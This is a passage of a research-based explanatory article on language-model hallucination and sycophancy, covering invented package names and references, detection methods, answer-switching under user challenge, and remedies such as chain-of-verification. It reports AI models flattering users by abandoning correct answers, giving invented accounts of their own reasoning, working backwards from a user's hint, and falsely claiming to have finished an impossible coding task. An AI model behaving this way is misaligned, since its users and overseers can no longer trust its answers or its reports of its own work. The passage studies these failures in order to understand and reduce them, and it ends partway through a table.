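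Within about six months, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 false names (1.1%), at least one of them with malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to keep attackers out. Churilov's list of 104 shared names had been public by mistake for that whole period, and only one of them was registered, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. But the sample was too small to detect anything less than a roughly tenfold increase in the registration rate. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

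### Asking who wrote a book that does not exist

A false reference usually has several parts, and a model may be less consistent about some than others. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used this difference in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They asked six models for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for each exact title. GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles, the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT 59.6%, and Llama 2 70B 66.2%.

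They then tried to detect the false titles using only the model that had produced them. In one method, they asked it directly, up to ten times, whether the reference existed. They borrowed the other from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask for details. They asked the model in three separate sessions who had written the work, then had it estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the model named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and four other people in another.

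Both methods worked well with GPT-4. Given one real and one invented title, the authorship test would rank the real one higher about 88% of the time, and the best direct question would do so about 89% of the time. Asking about authors worked better than asking directly for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, perhaps because models easily answer "yes" when asked about a plausible title. Neither method was effective for the smaller Llama models.

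Tests of this kind can miss an invented reference. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman as the authors. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, and the false title was similar enough that GPT-4 gave their names each time. The tests can also wrongly flag a real paper, since a model may know that the paper exists but not who wrote it.

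Agrawal and colleagues infer that hallucination is partly a problem of how models generate text, since the same model can produce a false reference and detect it. That inference is reasonable for the titles the test catches, but detecting a false reference does not show that the model could have produced a true one instead.

Spracklen and colleagues also asked four models directly whether particular names were valid Python packages. Their test included real names as well as invented ones, unlike Zhang and colleagues' test of false factors and senators, so a model could not do well just by rejecting everything. Three of the four models were right more than 75% of the time about names they had produced themselves. The fourth, CodeLlama, called nearly everything valid. The names were a random sample, so the result does not show whether a model would reject the invented names that it repeats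 every time.

### Counting meanings instead of words

Two general methods detect fabrications by sampling several answers and looking for disagreement. But correct answers also vary in wording, so a measure that compares strings of tokens would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a sign of uncertainty.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping the answers by meaning. Another language model, or a smaller specialised one, judges whether two answers imply each other, and if they do, they go in the same group. The score is the entropy of the groups. The simpler version needs only the text of the answers and uses each group's share of the answers as its probability. The fuller version weights the answers by the probabilities given to them by the model that generated them.

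Suppose we sample ten answers to each question, and all ten are worded differently. Comparing strings would give the same entropy every time, $\log 10$ or 2.30. Grouping by meaning gives quite different results:

| Question and answers | Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of France: all say Paris | 10 | 0 |
| Sorting grep's results: three say "--sort=date", three say no such option exists, four give four other commands | 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.64 |
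| The same question to another model: all say "--sort=date" | 10 | 0 |

The method is designed to detect the case in the second row. It misses the case in the third, because a fabrication that recurs gets the same score as knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In one of their examples, a model sometimes gives the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one that differs by a single letter. They state clearly that errors a model makes consistently are outside the method's scope, so it would miss most of the package names that came back ten times out of ten.

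The method does fairly well within its scope. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for both entropy based on wording and a probe trained on the model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that arbitrary errors are the main kind, since the probe could in principle detect consistent errors too and still did worse. That seems too strong, because a poor probe would give the same result. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

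Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different things. The researchers had a language model split 21 GPT-4 biographies into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then compared new answers to those questions. Detectors give low scores to claims after a first fabrication partly because other samples never mention those claims, and this method avoids that problem. But the questions may introduce the error. A model given the claim that "--sort=date" puts the newest files first might write the question "In what order does grep --sort=date list its results?" Most answers would probably be "newest first", as with ls, and the invented option would look well established.

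The other method, from Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, scores each sentence of an answer. In the version that is easiest to follow, the software samples $N$ further answers to the same question and asks a language model whether each one supports the sentence. The score of sentence $i$ is

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n ,$$

where $x_i^n$ is 0 if sample $n$ supports the sentence, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the reply is unclear. A sentence that 18 of 20 samples support scores 0.1 and is probably true. Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 biographical and other encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, in which human annotators found only 27% of the sentences fully accurate. They report that it detected false sentences better than the model's own token probabilities did.

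This version counts any answer that omits a detail as failing to support it. It would therefore flag an invented detail that no other answer mentions, such as "--sort=date-desc", but also a true detail that most answers leave out. Another version looks only for contradictions, so it is less likely to flag rare details, whether true or invented. Neither version detects a false statement that appears in every answer.

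### A game of twenty questions

Answers in a conversation can agree with each other even if they aren't based on anything. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. One player thinks of an object, and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person who plays fairly picks, say, a spoon at the start and bases every answer on that choice.

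A chatbot can play the same part without having picked an object. It says it has thought of one and keeps its answers consistent with each other. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, it names something that fits them all. If the user then regenerates that reply, the object might change from a spoon to a whisk. Both fit the earlier answers, which had narrowed the possibilities but not to a single object.

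The argument is only that a model need not have fixed an object, so it allows for cases where a model has. Claude 3.5 Haiku had "rabbit" ready before it wrote the line of verse ending in that word. A reasoning model could also write "spoon" in its private reasoning before the first question, and if that text stayed in its context, the game would have a real answer.

The game also shows why it matters at what point in a conversation one takes samples. After twenty answers, perhaps only a spoon still fits, and every new sample will be "spoon", although the model may not have chosen it when the game began. Similarly, if a user asks ten times in the same chat what "--sort=date" does, the replies may agree because they all follow from the same earlier answer. To learn whether the model would offer the option without that answer, the user has to start again from the original question.

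### The reader of a single answer

Most people see only one answer, so they cannot tell whether a name in it would recur and have to judge it by how it reads. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar varied how conversational a chatbot was. The more conversational it was, the less people applied their usual suspicion that machines lack human judgement, and the more they trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for verifying the information made people more sceptical.

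The experiment concerns a chatbot's manner, but the grep answer is convincing even without a friendly tone. It names a familiar program, uses an option of the usual form and explains what the option does. A programmer who knows the conventions may find it more plausible than a beginner would, for the same reason that Sloan would have guessed Claude's Ruby methods. A user who runs the command at least gets an error message, but someone who copies a false reference into a bibliography or installs a package that an attacker has registered does not.

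## Why the model replaces its answer when challenged

The chatbot that invented "grep --sort=date" explained the option fluently, but after one complaint it apologised and suggested "grep --order-by=mtime". Both responses came from the same process, in which the model continues the text with what is likely to come next. In most text, an explanation follows a recommendation, so the model went on to support its false claim. The complaint then changed the context, and in the conversations used to train chat models, an objection usually leads to an apology and a new answer.

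The complaint contains some information, because the user tried the command and got an error message. If we take the made-up probabilities used earlier, rule out "--sort=date" and rescale the rest to add up to one, the probability of the statement that no such option exists rises from 0.285 to about 0.39, and the other inventions together come to about 0.37. But the complaint rules out only one guess. It doesn't show which options grep really has, so "--order-by=mtime" is another guess. If the reply opens with "I apologise for the confusion. Use", the correct statement becomes unlikely again.

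### Attachment to an answer and sensitivity to criticism

Researchers can measure how much a model's earlier answer influences its next one by removing the earlier answer from the context. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. They then told Gemma that another model, with a stated accuracy of 50–100%, agreed with its answer, disagreed, or gave no advice. (The other model did not exist.) They either left Gemma's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". Overall, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice disagreed, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%.

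The model did more than copy what it had written. In an easier task, it had to choose the even number from a pair, and the researchers replaced its right answers with wrong ones. It changed the wrong answers 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answers.

Kumaran and colleagues also compared the model's confidence with Bayes' rule. If the model gives its answer a probability $p$ of being right, and an adviser who is right with probability $r$ picks the other option, the probability should become

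$$\frac{p\,(1-r)}{p\,(1-r) + (1-p)\,r} .$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $r = 0.7$, confidence should fall from 0.8 to 0.63. When the answer was hidden, disagreeing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, on average. When the answer was visible, it moved confidence 2.0 times as far as it should have, after allowing for a rise of about 0.21 from seeing the answer. Agreeing advice had roughly the right effect. In this example, these averages would lower confidence in a hidden answer to about 0.37, and the model would switch. Confidence in a visible answer would fall to 0.46, but the rise of 0.21 would bring it back to 0.67, so the model would keep its answer.

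A model can give too much weight both to its own answer and to criticism of it, which explains much of the puzzle. Whether it changes its answer depends on which effect is stronger. GPT-4o showed both effects. But the advice in the experiment was presented as coming from a model with a stated accuracy, so the results don't show how much weight an ordinary user's complaint gets.

The attachment also appears when researchers change only the apparent author. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), six open models gave answers up to 26% more confidence when these appeared as their own than when a user supplied identical ones. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models also correct their own errors less often. Tsui placed the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, and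 let the model continue. The measure is

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})} .$$

The blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy when an error is the model's own instead of a user's. A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% after its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. The models could often correct the same error in a user's message, so many of the failures were not due to missing knowledge.

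The effect is much smaller for errors that models make naturally. When Tsui took mistakes that models had left uncorrected in their own answers and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to spot the rest. Tsui also acknowledges that moving an error into the user's message changes two things at once. The error has a different author, and the model must start a new reply after it, whereas the model can simply stop after an error in its own reply. A user's objection also makes the model start a new reply, which could be part of why the objection works.

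Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used in chat training. In the ordinary fine-tuning sets, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) examined the internal workings of models to find out why they rarely retract wrong answers. They used questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and kept the wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton but answer, when asked separately, that she was born in Chicago. They then had three models with 7–8 billion parameters continue from the wrong name. The models retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the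 model and the type of question.

A probe trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones did poorly on these answers, but it predicted well which ones the model would retract. When the researchers pushed the models' activations towards "wrong", the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, including right ones. When they pushed towards "right", the models retracted almost none. So when a model gives a false answer, its internal state often resembles its state when it gives a true one, even if it has the facts to refute the answer. The user's objection adds a sign that the answer may be wrong, which the model's own processing had not produced.

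Models often keep an earlier answer when new evidence contradicts it but the user doesn't object. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) describes dialogues about videos in which new clues ruled out the model's earlier answer. Open models repeated the refuted answer in 29–65% of such cases, and four leading commercial models did so in 15–29%. Instructing the model to ignore earlier answers did not improve accuracy in the one model tested.

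### Where the tendency to give way comes from

The usual explanation is that training makes models sycophantic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues challenged five assistants' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

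They then looked for a cause in the human ratings that developers use to train chat models. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and estimated how each feature affected people's preferences. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. But no single feature changed the probability that people would prefer a response by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful responses. When the researchers used a model of such ratings to select responses or train a chat model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The ratings therefore seem to encourage agreement, but not strongly enough to explain a figure like 98% by themselves.

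*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with the chat models made from them. After a model answered a multiple-choice question, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They grouped the questions by how strongly the model had favoured its answer over a wrong alternative. The three base models they could test abandoned at most 20% of their right answers in nearly every group. The released chat models abandoned more than half of the right answers they had favoured least strongly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had favoured most strongly.

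This counts against the idea that models give way simply because they imitate people on the internet. If they learned the habit from ordinary text, the base models should show it too. Human ratings are not the whole source either, because the habit was already present after fine-tuning on example answers, before any training on preferences. Preference training then reduced the habit in one family of models, but in another it grew at every stage. The evidence isn't settled. Yao and colleagues cite a study in which small base models abandoned their answers about half the time. Yao and colleagues' own test also recorded only a single letter, which a base model may repeat for reasons unrelated to confidence.

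Chat training could teach models to keep their answers when challenged, but developers seem to have done this more for ethics than for facts. *SPINE* (2026) tested models under repeated pressure, and all of them gave way more often as the conversation went on. It notes that training penalises models for endorsing stereotypes but does not similarly teach them to maintain a correct factual claim when a user persists.

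### Corrections, new errors and abandoned right answers

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models in 67,640 conversations. In each, a model answered a question from one of seven classification tasks and then faced one of five challenges. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. They changed 27% of their answers when the challenge was "Are you sure?" and 57% when it was "I don't think so, are you sure?" GPT-4 changed 13% of its answers, and Claude 1.3 changed 62%.

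Laban and colleagues call this sycophancy, but random switching would also lower accuracy. Suppose a model gets 75% of yes-or-no questions right and then reverses 40% of its answers at random. Its accuracy falls to 55%, because most of the answers it reversed were right. The models did better than random, since all of them changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones.

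A model that changes its answer may correct a mistake, replace one mistake with another, or abandon a right answer. Yes-or-no questions can't show a model replacing one mistake with another, because the only alternative to a wrong answer is the right one. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) counted all three outcomes, using 2,511 school maths problems and 2,600 that have no solution. The unsolvable problems resemble the grep question because the right reply is that the expected kind of answer doesn't exist.

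At first, GPT-4o recognised 41% of the unsolvable problems as unsolvable. When the researchers challenged its wrong answers to the others, it repeated about three quarters of them, corrected 5–10%, and gave new wrong answers to the rest. So when it changed a wrong answer, the new one was usually wrong too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 34–46% of its wrong answers after a question such as "Are you sure?" and repeated nearly half. But when the user asked "Shouldn't it be 36?", it corrected only 13% and gave a new wrong answer 39% of the time. Both models kept at least 98% of their right answers to the solvable problems, which were easy for them.

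*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) used 200 harder maths and reasoning questions and found that the models' answers were much less stable. The table shows how many right answers each model abandoned and how many wrong answers it corrected.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": abandoned, corrected | "You are wrong!": abandoned, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2, 7 | 14, 11 |
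| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72, 6 | 30, 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9, 10 | 93, 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6, 12 | 14, 18 |

Claude abandoned 71% of its right answers when told it was wrong, but only 7% when asked if it was sure. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, which is hard to explain if models simply defer more to stronger objections. Other tests give lower rates for the mild question. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while false counter-claims changed 15–34%. The figures vary too much by model, question and wording for any one to be a general rate.

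Questions with short factual answers are closer to the grep case, because the model has to produce an answer instead of picking one from a list. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 200 trivia questions, and it got 119 right. An objection that offered no alternative made it abandon 71 of its correct answers (60%) and correct 12 of its 81 wrong ones (15%). Asking it to answer again, without saying it was wrong, corrected none. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports similar correction rates of 12.5% and 14% in even smaller models.

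Sometimes a challenge brings out the right answer, particularly if the model can reason at length before answering again. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and limited the length of its replies. With at most 96 tokens, the model corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%. Each question had four options, so replacing every wrong answer with a random choice among the other three would correct about a third of them. Since the model corrected 43%, the longer replies must have helped it find some of the right answers.

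Lee also gives a simple rule for when challenging a model improves its accuracy. If it first gets a share $a$ of questions right, corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers, and abandons a share $k$ of its right ones, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k ,$$

which is positive when $a < c/(c+k)$. In Saadat and Nemzer's test with "Are you sure?", the threshold works out at about 95% for Gemini 3 Pro, which got 84.5% right at first, so the challenge helped. For GPT-5.2 it is about 14%, far below its initial 66.5%. A user who challenges every answer may therefore end up worse off, though the grep user, who has seen the command fail, has no right answer to lose.

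Lee's result may not apply to invented options. A model can often solve a maths problem by working through it again, but it cannot deduce grep's options. Longer reasoning would help only if it led the model to recall the manual.

### Telling knowledge from compliance

A corrected answer doesn't show that the model recognised its mistake, since it might have changed any answer that the user questioned. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes "unsupported yielding", in which a model abandons a right answer although the user has given no new information, from "rational updating", in which it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. To tell which is happening, researchers need to vary whether the objection is justified and see whether the model responds differently.

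In Tran's experiment, simply stating the right answer corrected 57 of the model's 81 errors (70%), but stating a plausible wrong answer made it abandon 77 of its 119 right answers (65%). The model seems to have followed whatever the user supplied, though the two figures come from different questions, so the comparison is imperfect. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested models that had resisted one wrong answer to a medical question by then suggesting either the right answer or another wrong one. Most models adopted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. GPT-5.2 was much better at accepting only the right one, even though its answers were unstable under "Are you sure?" in Saadat and Nemzer's test. Perhaps it can assess a specific suggestion better than a vague doubt.

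Another test is whether a model gives up its loosely held answers first, as it should if it treats an objection as evidence. When Yao and colleagues had the user name a wrong alternative, the chat versions of OLMo-2, Mistral and Llama 3.1 adopted it even for nearly all of their most firmly held answers. Qwen2.5 did so for about a quarter of these. Yao and colleagues reasonably describe the behavior of the first three models as compliance.

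Starting a new chat can help show whether the model had the right answer available. Tran took 81 questions that the model had still answered wrongly after one request to answer again, and asked them in a new chat. The model got none of them right. When the user supplied the right answer instead, the model adopted it in 75–95% of cases, depending on the wording. It was apparently relying on the user for the answers to these questions.

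A model that adopts a user's false claim may not be trying to please the person reading its answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a user's false claim. The claim had about the same effect whether the models were told that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The models also followed a false claim more often when it came from a source described as reliable than when it came from the user.

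Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes largely from giving too much weight to a claim in the context. Their result is good evidence that sycophancy is not a calculated attempt to win the user's approval. But training could still reward agreement with users until it became a habit that persisted whoever was reading. Most of their tests also put the claim in the original question rather than in a later objection.

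A low rate of giving way is not necessarily a good sign. In one comparison of models, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a more credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were right, so Opus 5 was also rejecting many valid corrections.

One could test the grep reply in the same way, by telling the model that a real option, such as "--count", had produced an error. If the model replaced "--count" as readily as "--sort=date", it would be responding to the complaint regardless of what it had learned about grep. Some doubt would still be reasonable, since the user might have a different version of grep.

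### Invented accounts of the mistake

After objecting, the user may ask why the chatbot recommended a "--sort" option for grep when none exists. The chatbot might reply that it confused grep with ls, which does have that option. The model generates this explanation the same way it generated the option, even though the explanation sounds like a report of what happened.

A chatbot can apologise without having made a mistake. The science writer Janelle Shane got one to apologise for advice it had never given. Chatbots can also apologise and keep the same answer. In Lee's experiment, another small model, OLMo-2 7B, opened about 80% of its replies to a challenge with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but changed only 20% of its correct answers.

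Models can also give false explanations for right answers. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the approximate size of the sum, another computed its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It presumably learned to describe addition from people's explanations, while training shaped its actual method separately.

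*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, gives the same general explanation, that a model's account of its reasoning may reflect how people explain such things in the training text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further, stating that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. That is probably too strong, given the results of *Introspective Coupling* (2026), in which researchers trained models to predict how they would behave in other circumstances. When the models' behaviour later drifted, their predictions matched the new behaviour better than they matched the answers the models had been trained to give.

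Such results suggest that models can learn some introspection, but not that they introspect by default. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) says that for a model's description of its behaviour to count as introspection, it must match the behaviour and share a cause with it. In its experiments, models learned a new behaviour long before they could describe it accurately.

The explanation "I confused grep with ls" could meet the first condition by luck. The two programs have similar options, which is a plausible source of the error, and a person who knew both would suggest it without having seen inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that models may tend to confirm hypotheses about themselves whether or not they are true, so asking the chatbot to confirm this one would not help much.

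## Ways to catch or undo a false start

A chatbot's account of its own mistake is more generated text, so it does little to prevent the next mistake. Other remedies change what is in the context when the model commits to an answer, or add evidence that the model did not write. Lamba and colleagues sort remedies into prevention, which changes a model's data or training, and mitigation, which repairs an answer after the model produces it. How far the answer has got also matters in the made-up grep example, where the chance of an honest answer falls from about 0.3 before the first word to 0.01 after "Use grep --".

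### Reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, often where the user can't see it. When it then chooses whether to begin its answer with "Use" or "There is no", its context contains that working as well as the question. On Zhang and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, asking GPT-4 for its working first cut its error rate from 83% to 4%.

The record is more mixed for facts a model has to remember. In April 2025, the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* gave results on PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about people. The last column below is the result of subtracting the other two from the total, assuming they are shares of all the questions.

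| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

o3 gave wrong answers twice as often as the older o1, and o4-mini three times as often. All three models reason before they answer, so reasoning alone can't explain the difference. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more right ones and more wrong ones. The last column fits this. But o3 was also less reliable when it did answer (64% right, against 75% for o1), perhaps because the extra questions were harder. o4-mini is a smaller model and knows fewer facts.

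The trend did not continue. When OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that with reasoning and web search switched on, the model's answers to typical ChatGPT questions were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. Again, both models reasoned, so the improvement must have come from something else, such as training.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' independent test of factual recall, includes results for the same model at different levels of reasoning effort, which helps isolate the effect of reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, got 77% of the questions right at high effort, 78% at extra-high and 79% at maximum. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, rose from 64 to 67, so wrong answers fell from about 13% to 12%. The gain is small, about what one would expect for questions that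 test recall, but the comparison has no setting without reasoning.

Writing out the steps also doesn't help if the model starts from the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not compute, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote a value for the cosine that would lead to 4. The researchers traced its features and found that it had worked backwards from the hint.

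### Backing up during the answer

The generation loop never deletes a token, but developers can add software that does. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Yiming Zhang, Jianfeng Chi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to produce a special reset token when its partial answer was turning harmful. The software then discards the partial answer and the model starts again. Unsafe answers fell from 6.1% to 1.5%. To use this against fabrication, a developer would need training examples in which a reset follows an invented fact, and the model would have to tell invented facts from real ones partway through a sentence. That is probably harder than spotting harmful text, which is usually recognisable from the words alone.

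*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* describes a method that relies on uncertainty instead of a learned reset token. During training, the model writes its answer in segments of fixed length. After each one, the software computes an uncertainty score $U_n$, which combines the segment's average entropy, how sharply entropy jumps from token to token, and its highest value. It then applies the rule

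$$\text{erase segment } n \text{ if } U_n > \Theta_n(e),$$

where $e$ is the number of times it has already erased that segment. The threshold $\Theta_n$ is based on the scores of other attempts at the same problem, and it rises with each erasure. The model rewrites an erased segment from the text before it. After a set number of erasures, the software accepts whatever the model writes. Reinforcement learning then rewards the segments that contributed to a right final answer.

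The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models this way and tested them on seven collections of mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each problem. In the abstract, they report relative gains of 5.3% for the 4B model and 6.5% for the 8B model over SAPO, which they call the previous best. The 4B model's average accuracy was 56.3%, up from 53.4% with SAPO. For the 8B model, another rival method, DAPO, had done better than SAPO, and the relative gain over DAPO was 4.3%, from 56.0% to 58.4%. The method made the 4B model's right answers more frequent, but the model was no more likely than one trained with DAPO to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts (about 75% for both).

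None of these tests involved remembered facts, and the method looks less suited to those. It erases segments where the model's uncertainty is high, but a model can fabricate with high confidence, as with the package names that came back ten times out of ten. If the model's uncertainty is the same in every attempt, few segments will exceed a threshold based on those attempts. The result also depends on where a segment begins. If the software erases the grep reply from "Use" onwards, the second try has a 0.3 chance of opening with "There is no". But if "Use grep --" belongs to an earlier segment that the software has already accepted, the model will most likely invent another option.

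A model can retract an error without deleting it. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after a model's uncorrected mistake, the model's blind spot for its own errors shrank by 89%. Like a user's objection, the word makes a correction a likely continuation. But most of the errors Tsui tested were planted and easy to recognise. The models could rarely recognise the natural errors they had left uncorrected, so "Wait" would have helped little with those.

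### Checking a finished answer

A model's draft is part of the context when it reviews that draft, so the review can repeat the error. Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, got round this by hiding the draft. The method has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would check the facts in the draft.
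3. It answers those questions without seeing the draft.
4. It writes a final answer using the results.

One task was to list people who shared a profession and a birthplace, such as politicians born in New York. Llama 65B's drafts contained on average 0.59 right names and 2.95 wrong ones. Verification reduced these to 0.38 and 0.68, which raised the share of right names from 17% to 36%. The share reached only 29% when the model wrote the checking questions and their answers in a single pass, with the draft still in its context. The check works because the model is more accurate when it answers individual questions than when it writes lists. It answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly, while only about 17% of the names in its drafts were right.

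Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of correct names relatively small, but more than a third of them were lost. The wording of the checks also mattered, because the model tended to agree with a claim posed as a yes-or-no question, whether or not the claim was true. For the grep reply, "Which options does GNU grep have for ordering its output?" would therefore be a better check than "Does grep have a --sort option?" Neither question would help if the model gave the same false answer every time.

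A few weeks later, Huang and colleagues (2023) published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had a model answer a question, review its answer and then improve it, without telling it whether the first answer was right. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. Several earlier papers had reported that self-correction worked, but Huang and colleagues pointed out that some of these had used the right answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%, since it no longer revised answers that were already right.

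The two papers are compatible. Huang and colleagues left the draft in view and asked the model to find problems in it, which suggests that it has some. Dhuliawala and colleagues asked small factual questions that a model could answer separately, and a chain of reasoning is harder to split into such questions.

Training has since changed the result for reasoning. Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash for improving its answer on a second attempt. Before this training, its accuracy on competition mathematics dropped from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After training, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. Today's reasoning models learn something similar when reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, because checking a step before relying on it makes a right answer more likely.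 Lee's experiment with longer replies is consistent with this. Most of this evidence concerns problems where a model can redo the work, which it can't do for a fact such as someone's birthday.

### Training a model to decline

When a model lacks a fact, the best answer it can give may be "I don't know". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built those models, describes one way to train a model to say so. The developers took passages from the model's training text, had the model write a factual question about each, and sampled several answers, which the model then graded against the passage. Where it had repeatedly given informative but wrong answers, the developers trained it to refuse. This ties the refusals to gaps in the model's knowledge rather than a human writer's.

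OpenAI demonstrated the effect of such training with questions that had no possible answer. According to its GPT-5 announcement, it took CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, and removed all the charts. o3 still gave confident answers about them 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Declining costs nothing here, because there is no right answer to lose, and the figures don't show how often GPT-5 would decline with the chart in front of it. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, also reports a less encouraging result. In an external test, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. (The essay credits Claude as its author, which is a reason for some caution.)

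On ordinary questions, GPT-5-mini's SimpleQA results with and without the instruction to guess imply that declining to answer withheld about one right answer for every ten wrong ones it prevented. Most users would probably accept that, but someone who can easily check each answer might prefer the guesses.

Artificial Analysis, the firm behind AA-Omniscience, tracks this trade as models change. What it calls the hallucination rate is

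$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}} .$$

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in September on GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis (2026)) and Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis (2026)):

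| Change of model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
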